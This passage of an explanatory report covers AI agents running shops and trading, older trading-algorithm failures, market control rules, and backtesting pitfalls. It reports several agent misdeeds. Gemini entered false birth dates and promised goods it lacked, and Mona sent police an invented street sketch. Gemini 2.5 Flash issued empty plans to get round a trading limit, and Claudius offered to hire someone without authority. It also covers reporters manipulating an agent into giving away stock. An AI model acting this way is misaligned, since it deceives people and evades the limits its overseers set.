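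How reasonable the losses were depends partly on who bore them. Nof1 funded Alpha Arena itself and lost roughly $125,000 over the two rounds. In May 2026 it raised $15 million from investors including SUI Group, so the trials may have been a good investment despite the trading losses. DX Research Group's first fleet traded with its users' money. The users knew the event was experimental, and they withdrew about 395 ether less than they had put in. The company kept a record of 7.5 million decisions to use in building its next system.

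## What agents did when they bought stock and ran shops

Agents that run shops usually lose money more slowly than agents that trade with leverage, so shops are a gentler test of whether agents or their developers learn from live losses. The best-documented examples come from Anthropic and Andon Labs, which have put language models in charge of several small businesses since 2025.

### A month of snacks and metal cubes

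In spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Claudius was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

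The largest loss came from metal cubes. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It then bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid. This was an error rather than an experiment, because Claudius could have looked up the cost before quoting a price.

Claudius also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have earned about $85 without any need to test prices, since the customer had already named one.

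Claudius hardly experimented with prices. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. It gave many discounts to customers who pressed for them, which is a poor way to find out what customers in general would pay.

Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. On a $3 drink that cost the shop $2, the discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius could keep notes, but Anthropic found that learning and memory remained substantial problems. Anthropic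 also suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

### Which changes helped

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The business grew to three cities, and by the end it rarely had a loss-making week. Several changes dealt directly with earlier mistakes:

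- The inventory system always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item.
- Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. This raised prices and lengthened waits, and Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes.
- Claudius could collect payment before it ordered a special item, so a customer could no longer leave it with an unwanted cube.

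Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

These measures work even if the agent has learned nothing from losing money on the cubes. Claudius didn't need to remember its earlier losses if it could see what a cube cost when it set the price. The developers had learned from the losses and changed the shop's procedures accordingly. It's hard to say how much each measure contributed, because Anthropic also changed the models and the instructions, and customers grew tired of asking for discounts.

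A supervising agent helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to grant discounts and other favours. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

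Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Suppose two agents each wrongly approve 30% of bad discounts. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of the bad discounts get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 30% get through, and the second agent adds running costs without stopping any more bad discounts.

The improvements also depended on customers acting in good faith. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated an agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The free goods included a PlayStation, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

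### The onion contract

During the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to fix the January price of a large quantity of onions. Cash enthusiastically proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they then cost more than 65 cents a pound, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay it.

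At 80 cents a pound, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. But the proposed terms set no maximum, and at $2 a pound the shop would have owed $540. Neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans contracts of this kind, and Cash called off the deal before it became binding.

Nobody lost any money, but the shop had no procedure for catching such a deal and relied on a bystander who knew the law. The human check on purchases might well have missed it, because the shop would not have bought or paid for anything until January. An agent that can't spend money can still make promises that its deployer may have to keep. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

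### A shop in San Francisco

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy for the leading models, according to its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. In April it opened Andon Market, a gift shop run by Luna, a Claude-based agent with a budget of $100,000. The founders had already made the project's biggest irreversible decision themselves by signing a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. Accounting Today reports the lease as separate from Luna's budget.

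*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, by the local television station KTVU, reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders told the station this was unlikely. In April the shop was down about $13,000. Schäfer, drawing on a report in *Der Spiegel*, writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that just under $62,000 of the budget remained after about four months. In September the news site SFGate put the figure at $60,000.

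Schäfer reports that the shop took in about $25,000 from 800 products and paid Anthropic about $26,000 in token fees for use of the model. Luna's token fees therefore came to about $32.50 per product sold, while the average product sold for about $31. If the revenue went back into the budget, total spending was about $63,000. Subtracting the token fees leaves $37,000 for stock, set-up and everything else, so the shop would have lost about $12,000 even with a free model.

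Some of that loss came from poor buying and pricing. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a visitor in April found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Luna priced one book at $48 although the label underneath gave the normal price as $25. It also planned to have customers phone it for prices, but the human staff overruled this and put up price tags. Luna still chose the prices.

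*On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the shop began, describes how much an agent learns from running a real business, from unreliable suppliers to conflicting cost data. But Luna retained some lessons poorly. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written.

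### A café in Stockholm

Also in April, Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini, about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), by early May the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left. Andon Labs hoped set-up costs explained much of the drop.

After about two months, Andon Labs calculated that Mona had spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken in $9,000, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs, according to a conference summary from AI Engineer (2026). The budget had shrunk by more than $16,000 in the first few weeks, so set-up and other fixed costs probably accounted for at least $10,000 of that drop.

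The other $6,000 is more worrying, because a café that pays its suppliers more than it takes from customers can't end its losses by growing. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The café may eventually use the napkins, which keep for years, but bread goes stale, and on some days Mona ordered too much of it. On other days it ordered bread too late, and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

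Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona repeated orders because earlier ones had dropped out of the model's context window. Requiring Mona to read a stock list before each order would probably have prevented some of the repeats, much as the visible purchase costs helped Claudius. Mona also knowingly ran one event at a loss to gain publicity, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*.

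Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with a GPT model, and the results improved modestly. This is weak evidence that the GPT model is better, because it took over an established café in a different season. In November the café was still unprofitable. It had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days tokens cost at least as much as customers spent (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

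With so few customers, Mona also needs a long time to learn how prices affect sales. Suppose the café sells 10 coffees a day, and a higher price would reduce that to 8. If customers arrive independently, Mona would have to charge each price for about 35 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, the weather or the tourist season might have changed demand by more than the price did.

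### What these losses are evidence of

Andon Labs says the San Francisco shop is meant to record what agents do with real money and authority, and to find their faults before other companies use them without supervision (PYMNTS, *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*). It says the shop is not a commercial venture, and the store's human lead said that the staff were not pushing sales (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). A deployer who needed the money would have stopped the candle orders sooner or picked a cheaper model.

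The agents were told to make a profit, so their failure to do so is still evidence about their ability. It is less clear how much of the work they did. Fortune (2026) describes businesses with no human decision-makers, in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. But Felix Carson, who works in the San Francisco shop, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", while the AI keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions when following them would leave the shop floor empty, though he also called it a decent manager.

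Andon Labs protected its San Francisco staff from the experiment by employing them itself, with guaranteed wages. Other people had no such protection. Mona, the AI agent running a Stockholm café, applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, which summarises Willison's criticism of the project. The café's accounts do not include the time police and suppliers spent on Mona's mistakes.

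### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' next trial, which began on 30 November 2026, three of the strongest models available each started five online businesses and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. These losses exclude the cost of running the models. The table also includes revenue figures from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

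| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude lost more than twice as much but found two products that people would buy. Energy reports for builders brought in $316 and same-day funeral programmes brought in $338, although the funeral business made the largest loss of all 15 businesses, at $503.

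The results of a three-day trial include the money spent on exploring but almost none of the benefit. If Claude's owner could run the energy-report business for another year, knowing that builders will pay might be worth far more than the $134 Claude lost. Astra's owner saved money but learned almost nothing about demand. Still, four sales are too few to show that the energy reports would ever earn back the money spent advertising them. Claude turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, while about 4% is typical for businesses run by people, though the comparison is a little unfair to a three-day-old website.

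The models also differed in how they treated other people. Gemini promised customers things it did not yet have. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one.

### Negotiating and buying for someone else

Large firms have let software negotiate with suppliers for several years, but within much tighter limits. In 2021 Walmart's Canadian business tried a system from the company Pactum on 89 suppliers of equipment and services for its stores. For example, the system could offer a supplier longer notice before Walmart ended a contract in return for a discount or more time to pay. Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that it reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved Walmart 1.5%.

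This result is much better than any of the shops achieved, but the evidence isn't independent, because Walmart employees helped write the article. Human buyers had tended to leave such suppliers on standard terms, so the 1.5% suggests that the software did better than not negotiating. It doesn't show whether the software did better than a skilled buyer would have. A bad trial could do little harm, because the old terms generally still applied if a supplier refused, and the software chose among terms that Walmart had already decided it could accept.

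Buying agents with fewer restrictions have overspent in simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models bargain with one another over the prices of real products. Some buyers agreed to pay more than the budget in their instructions. Others, told that they had plenty to spend, paid more than the normal retail price. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from the same year, buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so they often missed better ones. Newer models may make both mistakes less often, but a payment card with a $500 limit would block a $600 purchase whichever model the buyer used.

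### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, is the costliest example of automated buying, and it predates all of these agents. In 2018 it began buying houses to renovate and resell, relying on a pricing model to decide what to offer. Employees took part in the purchases, so the model was not strictly an agent. The business was profitable only if Zillow could predict what a house would sell for three to six months later.

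In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, which made its purchases look better than they were. Zillow raised its offers and bought much faster, partly to catch up with its rival Opendoor, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. Then price growth slowed. Between July and September, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 it owned at the end of September. In November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

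A shop that posts a bad price can see the result the same day, but Zillow had to wait months to learn whether it had paid too much for a house. In that quarter it was buying about 105 houses a day. If the wait was four months, Zillow would have bought 12,600 more houses before the first result arrived. At 10 houses a day, it would have bought 1,200 in the same four months. The pricing model would have made the same errors, but Zillow would have owned far fewer overpriced houses. It was buying quickly to avoid falling further behind Opendoor, though, and slower buying would have widened the gap.

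## When trading algorithms ran out of control, and what the control rules require

Small live trials are safe only if hard limits stop losses in time. Some of the best evidence on this comes from three failures of older trading software. None of the programs was a learning agent. Two followed bad instructions, and the third was old code its owner had stopped using. The automatic limits that applied worked immediately. Most of the damage happened because a limit was missing or too loose, or because the firm relied on people to notice a warning.

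### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. that day, a US mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. That September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash. According to the report, the program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

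That afternoon, fast trading firms bought the contracts, found few other buyers and sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. High volume usually means that many people want to trade, but these trades also counted as volume, so the program sold faster. With a 9% target, for example, a program sells 900 contracts if 10,000 change hands in a minute. If firms pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy.

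The program finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

The E-mini fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Some sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

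The exchange's pause worked, but the program lacked a price limit. A cap on order size might not have helped, because the company wanted to sell all 75,000 contracts. People still disagree about how much the program contributed to the crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the rest afterwards, largely while prices were rising. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over large orders he had placed that day and meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

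### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones, called child orders, and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and did not test the function again.

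In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, they switched on Power Peg, which, without its counter, kept sending child orders for customers' orders it had already filled.

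In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router was out of control.

Knight checked orders before they entered the router but had no adequate check on those that came out. Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have exposed the fault. Knight's price cap didn't apply to these orders because they arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

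Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

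The error also changed the prices other traders got: some got worse prices and others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised it for making only the changes needed to prevent the same problem. Knight learned too little from this loss to prevent one 60 times as large ten months later.

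### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which later fined the bank, describes the error in its *Final Notice* (2024).

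The trader checked the total in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure, because prices were missing there too. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

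| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders could still trade when the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
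| Citigroup sold shares | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks, which no trader can override, immediately stopped more than half of the basket's value. They applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The $2 billion limit was too high to catch a typical mistake early, since it was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which would have been worth about $166,000.

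Either of two other hard blocks would have stopped the whole basket. One was a limit on the basket's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013 but the London desk lacked. The other would have cancelled any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. London applied this block only to orders that took a different route to the market.

The algorithm that received the remaining $189 billion was designed to spread its sales over the day. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the total, which also limited the loss. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

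People monitoring the market didn't stop the sale. The usual desk had handed over monitoring to another desk six minutes before the mistake because staff were on leave. The second desk received 284 alerts about large orders, but its staff phoned colleagues and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of these alerts, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the error and cancelled the orders.

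Within five minutes of the first sales, a broad European share index was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

Citigroup then gave the London desk a basket limit of $4 billion, reduced the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit would stop a repeat of this error, but it is nearly 70 times the intended sale, so only other controls could stop a basket 50 times too large.

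### The US rule

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Knight had to comply from July 2011, more than a year before its failure. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to securities exchanges and similar trading systems. As the SEC explains, such a broker must:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
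- block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders;
- keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness every year, with the chief executive certifying that they comply.

Knight had concluded that it complied with the rule after a review that mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The review did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The case was the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. Knight settled it for $12 million, less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm.

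The rule also covers orders that customers place through a broker's access to the market, so a broker has to apply these checks when a customer's AI agent sends the order. The checks do little to protect the customer, though, because an agent can lose everything in a $5,000 account through ordinary-looking trades that never exceed a credit limit. The rule doesn't cover futures or most cryptocurrency trading, so it wouldn't have applied to the program in the Flash Crash or to most of the trading agents whose results companies have published since 2025.

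### The European rule

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading go into more detail about how firms should develop and run their software. They form part of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, and the technical requirements are in a regulation known as RTS 6. Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU. The ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, explains how supervisors expect firms to apply them. In outline, a firm has to do the following:

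1. **Test the algorithm.** The firm checks that it works with the exchange's systems and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The firm's systems must also cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. After any material change, the firm tests again.
2. **Deploy it under control.** Before launch, the firm limits the number of securities and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions.
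3. **Check every order before it leaves.** The firm sets a price range, a maximum value and a maximum quantity for each order. It also limits the number of messages an algorithm can send and how often a strategy can repeat without someone stepping in.
4. **Watch trading as it happens.** Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor the algorithm, with alerts arriving within five seconds.
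5. **Keep a kill switch.** The firm must be able to cancel its open orders immediately. An early draft, *RTS 6* (2015), explains that this should work for all orders or only some of them, so the firm must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

Some of these requirements address the faults at Knight and Citigroup. ESMA expects firms to compare the total of all child orders with the original order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. That check would have stopped Power Peg. ESMA also recommends that traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again, which would have given the Citigroup trader another chance to notice the wrong number.

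A European firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains responsible for it. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must apply its own checks to their orders, even if the clients have checks of their own. The rules still apply to an order that a person approved if an algorithm chose its price, timing or size.

### Whether firms follow the rules

The basic limits are now common. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten firms examined had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. The firms introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely, the kind of live trial that supporters of cautious exploration recommend. Many firms fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had been used elsewhere for years.

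Testing was weaker, with some firms simulating too few market conditions or having no written test procedures. Some compliance staff also knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. The regulator obtained formal commitments to improve from two of the ten firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review used documents, data and meetings, but it relied heavily on firms' own assessments. Knight's own assessment had also been favourable, so the review is better evidence that controls exist than that they would work in a crisis.

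US inspectors still find faults like those in the older cases. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists problems at brokers that include order limits too loose for the firm's business, certain order types that bypass the checks, and temporary credit limit increases with no procedure to reverse them. Citigroup's 15% threshold was a similar temporary change that became permanent. Some brokers also relied on a supplier's controls without understanding how they worked.

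ESMA reports that most European firms had built order checks into their trading by 2024, but that the checks varied and weren't always robust. Its briefing is guidance and adds no legal duties, and the FCA's review creates no new requirements.

In February 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular with new rules for algorithmic trading by ordinary investors. It makes brokers responsible for the algorithms their customers use and requires each algorithm to have an identifier from the exchange, which lets the exchange use a kill switch on that algorithm alone. If users can't see how an algorithm makes decisions, its provider must register as a research analyst and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes.

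### What carries over to agents that learn

A check on an order's size works the same way whether the order came from a typing error, old code or a language model's bad output, so a deployer can use limits like these without being able to explain the model's decisions. Knight's router could do enormous damage before anyone understood the cause, and an agent that trades every few minutes can do the same to a small account overnight.

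Testing is harder to apply to language-model agents. Knight's router did the same thing every time it received the same kind of order, so one test of the old code could have exposed the fault. A language model may respond differently to the same situation, as even the most consistent model often did in DX Research Group's tests. A single successful test therefore proves little, and the deployer would need to repeat each test many times.

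The agent may also change after the test. ESMA suggests that firms consider testing again when they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested one. An agent's notes can change its behaviour without retraining, as with the DX agent that kept trading on a deleted strategy. A firm that checked only for changes in the model or the code would have missed this.

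An agent may also find a way around a limit. ESMA warns that traders shouldn't be able to get a blocked order through by splitting it. An agent that learns that its $10,000 order was too large might well try ten orders of $1,000, without intending to evade a rule. Nof1 saw something similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash issued empty trading plans to get around a limit on how often it could hold. The size limit therefore has to cover the agent's total trading over a period as well as each order.

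Order limits also miss harm done through normal-sized orders. FINRA warns that an agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that hurt investors or markets. An agent that had learned to spoof might keep every order within the permitted price and size. Under both US and European rules, firms are also expected to look for manipulation, but they have to recognise it from a pattern across many orders, often after some harm is done.

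The EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list is open to review every year. ESMA asks firms to account for AI when they set their limits and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Explaining this will be difficult for firms that use large language models, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its choice.

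### When stopping makes things worse

Critics of automatic halts point out that halts can remove buyers just when sellers need them. During the Flash Crash, many firms' software stopped trading because prices had moved sharply. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but the combined effect was to leave some shares with almost no genuine offers to buy. Sellers' orders then matched placeholder offers of a cent, which nobody had expected to be accepted.

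A pause across the whole market avoids some of this harm, because nobody can sell at absurd prices while buyers decide whether to return. The five-second pause did this for the E-mini but couldn't protect individual shares, which traded elsewhere without a similar pause. US exchanges later introduced halts for single shares and then price bands.

A kill switch also leaves a firm with everything it has already bought or sold. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, and its positions had built up evenly until then, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions. If the switch stops trading after a firm has bought shares but before it has sold futures to offset the risk, the firm would own the shares without the protection it had planned.

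This is a reason to design the stop carefully. Under the European rules, a firm can cancel some orders and leave others in place. ESMA describes responses that stop an algorithm in only one security or market. A firm can also block trades that add risk but allow those that reduce its existing positions, provided a person or a separate, simpler program can place them.

Delay often costs much less than letting a mistake continue. If a hard block had cancelled Citigroup's whole basket, the trader would have had to re-enter the $58 million sale. A 1% rise in share prices during the delay would have cost about $580,000, compared with the $48 million that Citigroup lost. A deployer whose agent trades a few thousand dollars has even less reason to worry that stopping the agent will leave the market short of buyers and sellers, unless thousands of other agents have the same limit and stop at once.

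## Whether simulations and paper trading predict live results

Tests that risk little or no real money have so far been good at finding faults in agents but poor at predicting their earnings. Developers can choose from five kinds of test, listed here roughly from least to most realistic.

| Test | What the agent faces | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past prices and news | How a strategy would have done in earlier booms and crashes | The model may remember the period |
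| Simulated market | Programs that trade with it | How other traders might react to its orders | Behaviour that nobody programmed |
| Replay | Recorded situations, one at a time | Misread instructions and inconsistent choices | How one decision changes the next situation |
| Paper trading | Live prices and pretend money | Decisions about events the model can't have read about | Some trading costs, and orders that fail |
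| Small live stake | The real market | Actual costs and actual counterparties | The effect of large orders, and rare losses |

### Past data that the model has already read

In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose 318% on the trading day after news of a government loan. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that a language model trained later was probably trained on both the news and reports of the surge. If the model buys after being shown the headline in a backtest, the profit is little evidence of judgement because of this problem, which researchers call look-ahead bias.

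In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Luna remembered past share price moves. Wang asked the model how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves correlated at 0.69 with the true ranking. For dates after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance.

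In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, in two six-month periods when the market rose by between 13% and 14%. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the period after the model's training data ended. The model's memory of the earlier period probably explains part of this drop. But Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a fall in performance can't prove this, because market conditions also change. Even two periods with the same overall return may differ in which shares did well and how much prices swung.

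A model that can recall an outcome may also fail to profit from it. Wang had six models trade in the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. All six might have remembered the first two years, and in some runs they saw the companies' real names. Yet none of the 91 runs earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that look-ahead bias is modest in return forecasts based on news. A deployer therefore can't correct a backtest by subtracting a standard percentage.

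Researchers usually try to stop models from using remembered outcomes by hiding names and dates, although a sudden crash may still be easy to recognise. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests its anonymisation by having ten different attackers try to identify the companies. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) weakens the influence of remembered outcomes while the model is answering. This cut one model's average backtest return by 67.1%. The method hardly changed the 2025 Sharpe ratios of the three larger models tested, as one would expect if it mainly removed memory and left ability intact.

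Backtests can also use information from the future even when the model hasn't memorized it. Many match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline published at 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% per trade when it could trade only at the next opening price after publication.

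### Choosing the best of many backtests

Suppose a developer tests ten strategies on one year of data, and all ten have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Chance typically shifts a one-year measurement by about 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate that the best of the ten will show a ratio of about 1.57 on average. An investor who sees only that result will think the strategy is excellent. More data helps only slowly. With five years of prices, the best of 45 worthless strategies is still expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.

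Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of attempts. If returns roughly follow a bell curve, their measure is approximately

DSR = Φ((S − S₀)√T)

where S is the best annual Sharpe ratio found, S₀ is what the luckiest of all the attempts would be expected to show without skill, T is the number of years of data, and Φ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 using the bell curve. By convention, a score above 0.95 counts as reasonable evidence of skill. The full formula also makes adjustments for lopsided returns and extreme results.

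Suppose the best strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2 after one year. If the developer tried only that strategy, S₀ is 0 and the score is 0.98. If it was the best of ten, S₀ is 1.57 and the score drops to 0.67. If it was the best of a hundred, S₀ is about 2.5 and the score drops to 0.30, because the best of a hundred strategies with no real edge would usually have a higher Sharpe ratio by luck.

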